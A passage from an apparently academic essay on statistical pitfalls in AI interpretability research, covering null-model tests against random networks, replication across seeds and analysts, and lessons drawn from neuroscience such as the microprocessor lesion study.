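Probes also succeed on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs 300 film-review sentences through a version of the language model BERT with random weights and averages the activations over each sentence. At every layer, it then tests whether the main directions of variation in these averages correlate with whether the review is positive. Several do, at *p* < 0.05. A simple probe also predicts the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

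These two results have different causes. The correlations are false positives from multiple comparisons, as in the salmon study. A grid of 12 layers and 20 directions, for example, involves 240 tests, which would produce about 12 false positives at a threshold of 0.05. According to the paper, its own correlations should disappear after correction. The probe's success may survive any correction, because random weights do not erase the input. Each word still has its own vector, so the average over a sentence reflects which words it contains, and a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but only the probe has learned to use it.

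The dead salmon is an imperfect analogy because its brain contained no information about the photographs, whereas a random network contains a great deal of information about its input. In interpretability, the false discoveries that are harder to detect are results that far exceed chance but do not exceed those from a random network.

Labelled features can be false positives. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then had a language model label the features and tested how well the labels predicted the features' activity. In many settings, the label scores and the autoencoders' reconstruction accuracy were similar for trained and random models.

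This is probably because text is itself a sparse mixture of words. Random layers scramble the words' vectors, but an autoencoder can still find a direction that is active mainly for one word or a few, and such a feature is very easy to label. Heap and colleagues concluded that a high average score does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned, and suggested also measuring how abstract the features are. A feature for sarcasm and a feature for the word "the" may have equally accurate labels, so the usual score does not distinguish a dictionary of abstract features from one of single-word features. Their result does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

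Causal methods can also produce false positives. Makelov and colleagues found a direction that changed GPT-2's answers even after they had given the MLP random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2025 in which circuit searches and methods for matching networks to algorithms produced explanations of random networks.

### A test against null systems

The remedy is to run the same pipeline on a number of null systems and see how often they do as well as the real one. If $T$ is the score for the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores for $B$ null systems, then

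$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

If three of 99 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, *p* is (3+1)/(99+1), or 0.04. The calculation counts the trained network in both the numerator and the denominator because, if the null hypothesis is true, it is another draw from the same distribution as the random networks. With $B$ random networks, it is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ networks. The smallest possible *p* is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05.

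Leaving the ones out of the formula above can make a result look more certain than it is. Cui and colleagues calculated *p* as the proportion of their 10,000 random maps that exceeded the real one, which can be zero, and kept voxels with a corrected *p* below 0.0001. With the ones included, the smallest possible *p* is 1/10,001 before correction, and correcting for thousands of voxels would push nearly any result above their threshold. In practice, their surviving voxels are those where no random map exceeded the real one. This is still good evidence, but 10,000 maps are too few to support such a strict threshold.

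The pipeline has to include any search the researcher performed. Suppose someone looks through 16,000 features for the one most closely related to deception and finds a correlation of 0.31. Testing only this feature would ignore the other 15,999, and a Bonferroni correction would require about 320,000 null systems. Repeating the search in each null system and recording the best correlation takes much less compute. If the best feature reaches 0.31 or more in seven of 99 random networks, *p* is 0.08, and the original correlation is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

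A small *p* can also occur when training made only a small difference. If a probe is right 84% of the time on a trained network and between 76% and 79% of the time on 20 random ones, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. The probe's accuracy on the trained network is 34 percentage points higher than guessing, but only 5 to 8 points higher than on the random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that in standard probing analyses, a test of this kind eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the size of the remaining effects.

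Comparisons with null models can take little compute. Many null systems require only one more run of the network, and shuffling labels requires no additional run. Sparse autoencoders are an exception. Training the dictionary is part of the pipeline, so a proper comparison requires a new autoencoder for each random network, which probably explains why researchers seldom use more than a few random networks.

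### Choosing what to randomise

*Null models in network neuroscience*, a 2022 review by František Váša and Bratislav Mišić, describes a range of null models, from liberal ones that preserve few properties of the original network to conservative ones that preserve many. A finding that beats a liberal null may depend on any property the null didn't preserve, while a very conservative null may preserve the effect the researcher is looking for. The main null models for neural networks test different claims.

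| Null system | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| All weights random except the word vectors | Architecture, input and learned word vectors | Does it depend on anything learned after the first step? |
| One block reinitialised | Everything learned elsewhere | Does it depend on what this block learned? |
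| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Does it depend on individual neurons? |
| Labels shuffled | The trained network and its activations | Could the analysis find this pattern in unrelated labels? |

Shuffled labels would expose the chance correlations in the BERT demonstration, but not the larger problem that a probe can succeed even on a random network. A probe trained on shuffled labels should perform at chance on new sentences, so a probe trained on the real labels would easily beat it on either a trained or a random network. Comparing a trained network with random ones does not rule out overfitting, which may explain both sets of scores if researchers use too few sentences.

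A random rotation multiplies every activation $h$ by the same matrix $Q$, which turns the whole space without stretching it. It is a good test of the claim that one particular neuron stands for sentiment, because the rotation mixes that neuron with all the others. For a linear probe, it is useless. If $w$ is the probe's direction, then

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w\cdot h,$$

so a probe trained on the rotated activations can do exactly as well as the original. A researcher who expected its accuracy to fall would reject a perfectly good result.

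Reinitialising a single block can show whether the block creates some information or passes it along. If a probe can read the tense of a sentence just as well after the block's weights are randomised, the information probably bypassed the block through the residual stream. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because the random block adds noise, which causes some of the same problems as ablation with an unnatural replacement value.

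A fully random network is usually too weak a null model for a circuit, since it cannot perform the task. A stricter null keeps the trained network and replaces the proposed circuit with random circuits of the same size. In 2024 Claudia Shi and colleagues developed tests along these lines to check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on it and whether it contains unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Those that researchers had built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

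Passing a null test rules out only the null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting dead-salmon errors a low bar. If a probe does much better on a trained network than on random ones, training made the information easier to read, but the network may still not use it. The test also does not show that the result will recur in another training run, or that only one explanation fits the network.

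Outperforming a null model does not confirm the label a researcher gives a finding. A feature that tracks deceptive transcripts better than any feature in 99 random networks may still be responding to conflict between people rather than deception, because random networks have not learned to represent either one.

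## Replication across analyses, random seeds and models

A finding can pass every null-model test and still fail to replicate when another researcher analyses the same network, retrains it with a different random seed or studies a different model. Neuroscientists have long had trouble replicating findings. Three large studies published between 2013 and 2022 measured the problem and traced it to several causes, only some of which more data would fix.

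### Low statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. In *Power failure*, Button and colleagues (2013) estimated the power of neuroscience studies from 49 meta-analyses covering 730 studies. They treated each meta-analysis's pooled estimate as the true effect and calculated how often a study of typical size would detect it. The median power was 21%, so a typical study would miss a real effect about four times in five.

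Low power also makes positive results less believable. If $R$ is the odds that a tested effect is real and $\alpha$ is the significance threshold, the probability that a significant result is true is

$$\frac{\text{power} \times R}{\text{power} \times R + \alpha}.$$

Suppose one tested effect in five is real, so $R$ is 0.25, and the significance threshold is 0.05. Then 80% of significant results are true if power is 80%, but only 51% are true if power is 21%. At low power, even the true results tend to exaggerate the size of the effect because only large estimates pass the threshold, as in the studies Vul's team examined.

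Power varied widely around the 21% figure. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the same 730 studies and found that median power ranged from 11% for studies linking single genes to traits to 50% for psychology, with brain imaging at 32%. Some of the lowest values came from meta-analyses that had found no effect. Larger samples might not have helped those studies, since there may have been nothing to detect.

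### One dataset, seventy teams

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, tested how much results vary when different teams analyse the same data. They gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles, together with nine hypotheses. Each hypothesis predicted that activity in a particular brain region would be related to a feature of the task, such as the size of a possible gain. The teams had up to 100 days to analyse the scans as they normally would and report whether each hypothesis was supported, yes or no.

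No two teams chose the same analysis. For one hypothesis, 59 of the 70 teams reported a significant result. Only four teams did so for each of three others, and between 15 and 26 did for each of the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, and the maximum possible is 50%.

The teams' underlying results were more alike than their answers. Before significance thresholding, the average correlation between two teams' brain maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 across the hypotheses. After thresholding, the median overlap between the voxels that two teams marked as active ranged from 0.00 to 0.06. Thresholding can turn a small difference in a voxel's value into a disagreement about whether the voxel is active. The teams' different thresholds were not the main cause of the disagreement, however, because the organisers found a similar amount when they applied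 one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps.

Some of the variation came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that were negatively correlated with those of most other teams, and four of the seven had failed to separate the effect of a possible gain from general activity during the task. When the organisers pooled all the teams' maps, they found significant activity somewhere in the brain for eight of the nine hypotheses, and support in the predicted region for four.

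A later project, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, made a similar comparison for fNIRS, which measures brain activity with light. Across 38 analyses of one dataset, at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses.

### Thousands of people

The third study examined how differences between people's brains relate to differences in their behaviour, such as whether people with stronger connections between two regions score higher on cognitive tests. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, combined three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. In their main analysis of 3,928 children, the median absolute correlation between a brain measure and cognitive ability or mental health was 0.01. Only the top 1% of correlations exceeded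 0.06, and the largest that replicated in other people was 0.16.

The median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. At that size, Marek and colleagues found that chance alone can shift a correlation by as much as 0.52 in either direction (the 99% range), so two careful teams can reach opposite conclusions. For 80% power at a threshold of 0.05, the number of people needed to detect a small correlation $r$ is roughly

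$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8}{r}\right)^2,$$

which gives about 300 people for a correlation of 0.16 and 2,200 for one of 0.06.

These numbers apply to single brain measures. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, combined many measures into one prediction and tested it on people left out of the training data. With this method, 75 to 500 people were enough for five of the six traits they examined, although they used a high-quality dataset and warn against generalising too far. Marek and colleagues agree with them that the required sample depends on the size of the effect, and add that lesion studies, interventions and comparisons within one person usually have larger effects and do not need thousands of participants.

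An ablation experiment intervenes on a network and compares it with itself, so we should not conclude that interpretability needs thousands of models. But as in brain imaging, a study needs more of whatever its claim generalises across. Scanning the same 25 people for another hour would have done little to show how brains and abilities are related in the population.

### What the sample is in interpretability

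Most brain research samples people. An interpretability study samples several kinds of things at once, and it can have 100,000 examples of one kind and a single example of another.

| What the researcher repeats | What stays fixed | What a repeated result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment, on new prompts | The network and the method | The finding holds for this network on prompts of this kind |
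| The analysis, with other settings or a newly trained sparse autoencoder | The network | The finding does not depend on one analyst's choices or one dictionary |
| The training of the network, from another random seed | The architecture and training data | Training of this kind tends to produce the mechanism |
| The study, on another model family | Perhaps only the general design | Language models tend to have the mechanism |

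A random seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Networks and sparse autoencoders both have seeds, so results reported "across seeds" may refer to either.

More prompts cannot make up for too few models. Suppose the effect of an ablation varies between models with a standard deviation $\sigma_m$ and between prompts within a model with a standard deviation $\sigma_p$. If a researcher tests $m$ models on $n$ prompts each, the standard error of the average, as an estimate for all models of that kind, is

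$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{mn}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_m$ is 10 percentage points and $\sigma_p$ is 30. Testing one model on 10,000 prompts gives a standard error of 10 points. Testing ten models on 100 prompts each reduces it to 3.3 points with a tenth as many runs. But if the question is only about the one model, the standard error from 10,000 prompts is 0.3 points.

A large set of prompts can also contain few independent examples. Wang and colleagues generated their 100,000 sentences about Mary, John and others from only 15 templates, so for a claim about sentences of this type in general, the effective sample size is closer to 15 than to 100,000.

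### One patient or many

In the 1980s neuropsychologists disagreed about whether to study patients singly or in groups. Alfonso Caramazza argued for single cases because averaging over a group makes sense only if its members have the same damage to the cognitive system, and researchers can find that out only by testing each patient in detail. Averaging KT, who read non-words perfectly, with WB, who could not read them, would describe a mediocre reader of non-words, unlike either patient. Defenders of group studies replied that any one patient may have been unusual before the injury, and that a theory about everyone needs evidence from more than one person.

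Averaging over networks can mislead in the same way. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that an attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Head 1 of layer 3 may copy names in one training run and do something unrelated in the next, so its average behaviour over ten runs would describe none of them. Researchers have to analyse each network separately, match the components by what they do, and then count how many networks have the mechanism.

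A single case is still enough for some claims. The patient KF alone contradicted the accepted theory of how information enters long-term memory. A single network can likewise show that something is possible, for example that a transformer trained only to predict text can learn to detect a repeated name and copy the other one. A single network is also enough when the claim is about that network alone. A developer who wants to know whether its deployed model can recognise safety tests has to study that model, and every copy has the same weights.

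A claim about language models in general needs evidence from more than one network. Neuropsychologists generalize from one patient to other people by assuming universality, which means that people share a cognitive architecture. Interpretability researchers can test the corresponding assumption by retraining a network with a different random seed, although this is very expensive for the largest models. A few runs can easily miss exceptions. If a mechanism appears in all of nine runs, the share of runs without it could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/9}$, or 28%, at the 95% confidence level.

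### Mechanisms that recur

Trott studied a very simple mechanism, an attention head that attends to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models (14 million to 410 million parameters). For each model at 16 stages of training, Trott recorded the most attention that any head gave to the preceding token while the model processed English stories.

These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and a single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all runs and sizes. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions in the network were much less consistent than their timing. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the results do not show that the heads played the same role in each model.

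More complex circuits also seem to recur, with the same algorithm but sometimes different heads. Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several of them, including one for subject–verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. According to Trott, the circuits developed similarly in smaller and larger models.

These results suggest that claims about what a circuit does will generalise better than claims about which heads do it. Trott distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond: they may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to similar partners or have similar weight geometry. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, correspond in the first four ways. They are also useful to almost any model that predicts text, so they are probably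 an unusually favourable example.

### Circuits that change with the analysis

Much of the instability in circuits appears even when the model stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With one of the fast approximations that researchers use to search for circuits, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

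They then drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement and repeated the whole search on each. Averaged over three tasks and three models, two circuits found this way shared 56% of their combined connections. If both had 20 connections, they would share about 14. The circuits were less stable in two Llama models with 1 billion parameters than in GPT-2 small.

Circuits agreed better, at about 80%, when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets or reworded the prompts. This is surprising, because new data should cause at least as much variation as resampled data. Part of the reason may be that resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the distinct prompts each time. The average for reworded prompts also omits one of the three tasks. The 56% is therefore a rough guide to how much circuits vary.

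Different search settings changed the circuits more. In one task, the model has to complete a date range with a later year than the first. Two versions of the search found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with only three connections in common. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was preferable on performance. On the indirect-object task, circuits of six and nine connections had just one in common. This is weaker evidence of a problem, because both circuits disagreed with the full model on more than two thirds of the prompts, and there is little reason to expect two circuits that cannot perform the task to resemble each other.

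As with the 70 teams' brain maps, the cut-off probably exaggerates the disagreement, because a connection that ranks just above it in one analysis may fall just below it in the next. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts all connections equally and could hide a stable core. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap under resampling exceeds 80%. Publishing every connection's score and the share of resampled datasets in which it was included in the circuit would be at least as informative.

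The method of comparison can also make circuits appear to agree. In July 2026 Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one in which training had kept 75% of the weights at zero. The two models' circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline, but the overlap was high when only the ten highest-scoring attention heads were compared. Some heads had tied scores, however, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the list. The overlap dropped sharply when Sheng and Fu chose among the tied heads at random.

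Suppose, for example, that four heads stand out in each model and a hundred others tie for the remaining six places in the top ten. Breaking ties by lowest head number could put the same six heads on both lists, whatever the two models have learned.

Another of Sheng and Fu's results does not depend on matching heads across models. Some components belonged to the circuit for proofs that combine several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components in the sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs but left accuracy on the single-rule proofs largely intact.

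### Features that change with the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders add another source of variation, because researchers can train more than one on the same network. Lin and Liu report that Patrick Leask and colleagues found many features in a larger autoencoder that a smaller one lacked, and showed that features from the larger one could break down into combinations of features from the smaller one. A feature is therefore not necessarily a basic unit of the network, because its boundaries depend partly on the autoencoder's size.

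Even dictionaries of the same size differ when trained independently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information useful for reconstructing activations and predicting text. Unstable features had little individual effect, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

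The unstable features still captured some real structure. Suppose a network uses a plane, a two-dimensional part of its activation space, without favouring any direction in it. One autoencoder may describe the plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. No feature in one dictionary closely matches any feature in the other (the best cosine similarity is 0.71), but both pairs cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in a synthetic model whose true structure they knew. Where it occurs, researchers can make reliable claims about the plane but not about any single feature in it.

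A feature's stability is therefore worth reporting along with its label, especially if the feature is supposed to reveal a rare behaviour such as deception, because the unstable features in this study tended to be rarely active.

### Proposed reforms and their record

Psychologists and neuroscientists responded to failed replications by sharing data and code and by preregistering studies, which means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before seeing the results. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* recommends this format for preclinical neuroscience. Some evidence suggests that the format changes what gets published. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported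 their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap.

Preregistration mainly prevents people from choosing an analysis because they like its result, but different people can still choose different analyses. The 70 teams had identical data and hypotheses the organisers fixed in advance, and their answers still varied. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues conclude that preregistration and sharing would not have prevented this variation, although they make it possible to measure.

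The proposals for interpretability have even less evidence behind them. Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to state the assumptions under which its evidence would establish that claim, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They argue that faithfulness and similar scores measure what happened after an intervention, and that inferring a mechanism from them always requires a further assumption.

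Their two audits found no paper with a section devoted to such assumptions, but one audit coded its 30 papers from abstracts and publication details, so a count of zero was almost inevitable there. Of the ten papers in the other audit, six discussed their assumptions in part, and only two clearly distinguished a good score from a justified causal claim. The two coders of the larger set agreed on how fully assumptions were disclosed in only 57% of papers, not much better than chance (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). The audits are reasonable evidence that the practice is rare, but they do not test whether adopting it leads to better conclusions. Lin and Liu say that disputes over such assumptions continued in econometrics, their model for the reform.

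Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses a narrower problem. Researchers often look at the results while an experiment is running and stop once they seem convincing. Ordinary error bounds do not allow for this. Someone who checks ten times at evenly spaced points, and stops at the first *p* < 0.05, will get a false positive about 19% of the time. Asiaee replaces the usual bound with one that holds at every point in the experiment simultaneously. For a score between 0 and 1 and a 95% guarantee, the margins after $n$ tests are

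$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} \quad\text{(one check)}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40\,\pi^2 n^2/6)}{2n}} \quad\text{(any number of checks)}.$$

After 1,000 tests, the margin is 0.043 for a single planned check and 0.095 for unlimited checking. A more elaborate version that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

The method also lets researchers concentrate on the interventions where an explanation seems to be failing, then give those tests less weight in the average so that it still describes the original range of interventions. No other reform here can offer bounds guaranteed by mathematical proof. When Asiaee applied the bounds to circuits for the indirect-object task, some apparent differences between methods turned out to lack statistical support. But the guarantee covers only one network and one stated way of choosing prompts and interventions,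 and does not extend to another training run or another analyst's definition of the circuit.

Rerunning a study's code is the reform that has been tested most directly. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that reads an interpretability study, reruns its code and checks whether the findings extend to new data or models. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. The system found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had found and reported 51 more. It agreed with the reviewers on over 80% of judgements, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run the code.

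This is good evidence that rerunning code reveals errors that reading a paper does not. The failure rate is harder to interpret, because many of the failures were missing software packages or similar technical faults, and a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. The human reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them assessed each project. Rerunning code also cannot show how much a result depends on the original analyst's choices. Even if each of the 70 teams had shared code that reproduced its own answer exactly, their answers would still have conflicted. The checks on new data and models go further, but they too start from the original team's finding.

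Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose continuous review on a shared platform, where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time after publication. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had prevented a direct comparison. Peer review can therefore miss such a conflict, but ordinary publication eventually resolved this one, so the example is not evidence for the platform. Lan and colleagues say that nobody should rely on such an auditing system until people have tested it in practice.

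None of these measures deals directly with variation between analysts. For that, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend running many defensible analyses of the same data and reporting all the results, preferably with more than one team involved. Their pooled maps are some evidence that this works, because they showed a consensus that the separate yes-or-no answers had concealed. Interpretability researchers could easily do the same for small models, since they can run dozens of circuit searches automatically and keep the connections that most of them find. Pooling removes only the errors that differ between analyses, so if every search relies on the same approximation, they may all produce the same error.

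## What full access to the weights changes

A neuropsychologist has to work with whatever damage a stroke has caused, usually in a brain that nobody tested beforehand. An interpretability researcher can read, copy, damage and retrain the whole model. This access reduces many of the difficulties that neuropsychologists have with their evidence, but usually doesn't eliminate them.

| What a network allows | The difficulty it removes | What remains difficult |
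|---|---|---|
| Reading every weight | Clinicians may mistake a severed connection for damage to a region | A connection may exist without carrying a signal |
| Repeating a run exactly | Patients' scores vary from day to day, which can create false dissociations | Results still vary from prompt to prompt |
| Testing one system intact and damaged | Clinicians have to compare a patient with other people | The rest of the network reacts to the damage |
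| Removing any set of parts | Strokes tend to damage the same neighbouring areas together | There are too many sets to test them all |
| Training again from a new seed | Nobody can raise the same person twice | Retraining the largest models is very expensive |
| Training a behaviour away | Clinicians cannot remove one ability and inspect every connection for changes | A behaviour can disappear while the component behind it survives |

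The most valuable benefit of full access is probably that researchers can test the same system intact and damaged. The patient KT read only 47% of irregular words correctly, but that score alone does not rule out that KT had always read them badly. If a model's accuracy drops to 47% when a researcher ablates an attention head, the ablation caused the drop, though the researcher still has to find out how.

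A component can be the source of a behaviour even if it barely changes when developers train that behaviour away. In 2024 Andrew Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium to be less toxic and found that the MLP vectors that promote toxic words had hardly changed. The model had learned to avoid activating them. A change in a component would not prove that it produced the behaviour either, because training alters many weights at once. A researcher would need to compare the component with the same one in a copy trained for equally long on something unrelated.

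### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can also build a network whose mechanism they know in advance and check whether a method finds it. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Miller and colleagues could tell that the reference circuit was at fault, rather than the three circuit searches, only because they used a compiled transformer and already knew its mechanism.

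The four-input network in which a cross-layer transcoder skipped a step is another example. These test networks have been most useful for exposing errors. A method that succeeds on them may still fail on a language model, because compiled networks are unusually tidy: most of their weights are zero, and each component tends to perform one function.

InterpBench, a collection of test networks that Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, reduces this problem. Its networks learn by gradient descent, as ordinary models do, but the training also pushes their internal computation to follow a chosen algorithm and keeps components outside that algorithm from affecting the output. The resulting weights look more natural, but they still lack the redundancy that ordinary training often produces, because the training is designed to prevent it.

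### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a much larger system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. This chip was used in the Apple I, and a nearly identical one ran the Atari video game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and the wires between them, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original Atari games. Jonas and Kording could record every voltage in the simulation and damage the simulated chip in any way they liked.

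They knew what a good explanation would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic. Engineers can explain each of these parts in terms of logic gates, and each gate in terms of a few transistors.

The researchers chose three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

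| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Some of the 385 transistors in the middle row stopped only one game when disabled. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor, and could pair it with a Space Invaders transistor to get a perfect double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that any program might need. A game fails if its program happens to rely on the missing operation, and testing a fourth game would probably change which transistors seem specific to one game.

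The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more often after the chip had drawn a pixel of a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting brightness. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip has only one physical type. Another analysis tested whether past activity in one part of the chip helped predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. A search for the main patterns of activity across all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design but explain little about how the chip processes information.

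Jonas and Kording partly blame the limits of their lesion results on the behaviours they chose. Starting a game involves many operations, and they think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can often isolate a behaviour in a similar way. For example, the sentences about Mary and John differ only in details that matter for choosing a name.

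Larger lesions might also have given a more sensible map. In a parable by Brown (2014), *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a whole graphics chip could reveal a similar division of labour, but they deny that locating a function amounts to understanding it. This seems right, because the neuropsychologist still doesn't know how the card produces a picture.

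The experiment shows that complete data and standard analyses can fail to produce an explanation. It does not show that the chip cannot be understood through experiments. Jonas and Kording say that a correct hypothesis about its structure would be fairly easy to test, but their methods did not produce one.

### Is a chip a fair comparison?

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a processor and the brain "provocative, but misleading". A processor runs whatever program someone loads, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". The brain's connections also change as it learns, and it has many circuits that can take over from one another. A small team of engineers designed the chip, while the brain evolved.

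Neural networks fall somewhere in between. Like a chip, a trained network responds in the same way every time, and its connections stay fixed while it runs. But its abilities come from training rather than a designer's plan, it often contains redundant parts, and most of what it can do is stored in its weights. (A prompt can act a little like a program, since it tells the model which task to perform.)

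The most damaging objection to the lesion experiment is Sejnowski's point that the instructions for Donkey Kong were software and not part of the processor. No transistor could therefore have been specific to the game. A neural network, however, can have parts that specialise in one kind of task, as the ablations by Han and colleagues suggest.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) ran a similar experiment on a system that avoids some of these objections, a small neural network that played Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had shaped both its wiring and its weights. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player, so it had learned a little.

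Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score. But cutting just one of those connections, an inhibitory one from the neuron to itself, did more damage than any other single cut. Without it, neuron 0 presumably sent the wrong signals to the rest of the network, which was worse than sending none. An experimenter who had removed only whole neurons would have concluded that neuron 0 was unimportant.

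Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed elements in combination and calculated each one's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Imagine adding the elements to an empty network one by one, in every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the elements in $S$ are intact, and $S_i^{\pi}$ contains the elements that come before element $i$ in order $\pi$, the Shapley value of $i$ among $n$ elements is

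$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i^{\pi})\right].$$

By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important. The researchers estimated the values from 1,000 random orders because even this small network has too many orders to test them all.

Shapley values give credit to redundant components that single lesions miss, but they can hide how components work together. If a network scores 1 when either of two components is intact and 0 otherwise, removing one has no effect, and each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If the network scores 1 only when both are intact, removing either one reduces the score to 0, but the Shapley values are still 0.5 each. To tell whether the components are redundant or jointly necessary, the researcher has to look at the results of ablating them separately and together.

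### Two paths and three explanations

Even perfect experiments may leave several explanations standing. To say when this happens, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by three choices. The researcher chooses a set of queries (questions about what the network does, with or without interventions), a set of admissible explanations, such as all possible circuits, and a measure of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

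$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, q(e)\big)\right],$$

where $\mu$ determines how often each query $q$ comes up, and $D$ measures the distance between the network's answer and the explanation's prediction. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the smallest error, leaving aside differences that the researcher has agreed in advance to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions as well as on the network.

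The same paper works through a network with two redundant paths. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components copy it, so $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either copy is 1. The admissible explanations are the four possible circuits: neither component, A alone, B alone, or both. To get a circuit's predictions, the researcher sets any component outside it to 0, and interventions on those components then have no effect.

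| | Ordinary inputs | $X=0$, but force $A=1$ | $X=0$, but force $B=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | $Y=X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Neither component | $Y=0$ | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | $Y=X$ | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | $Y=X$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both components | $Y=X$ | 1 | 1 |

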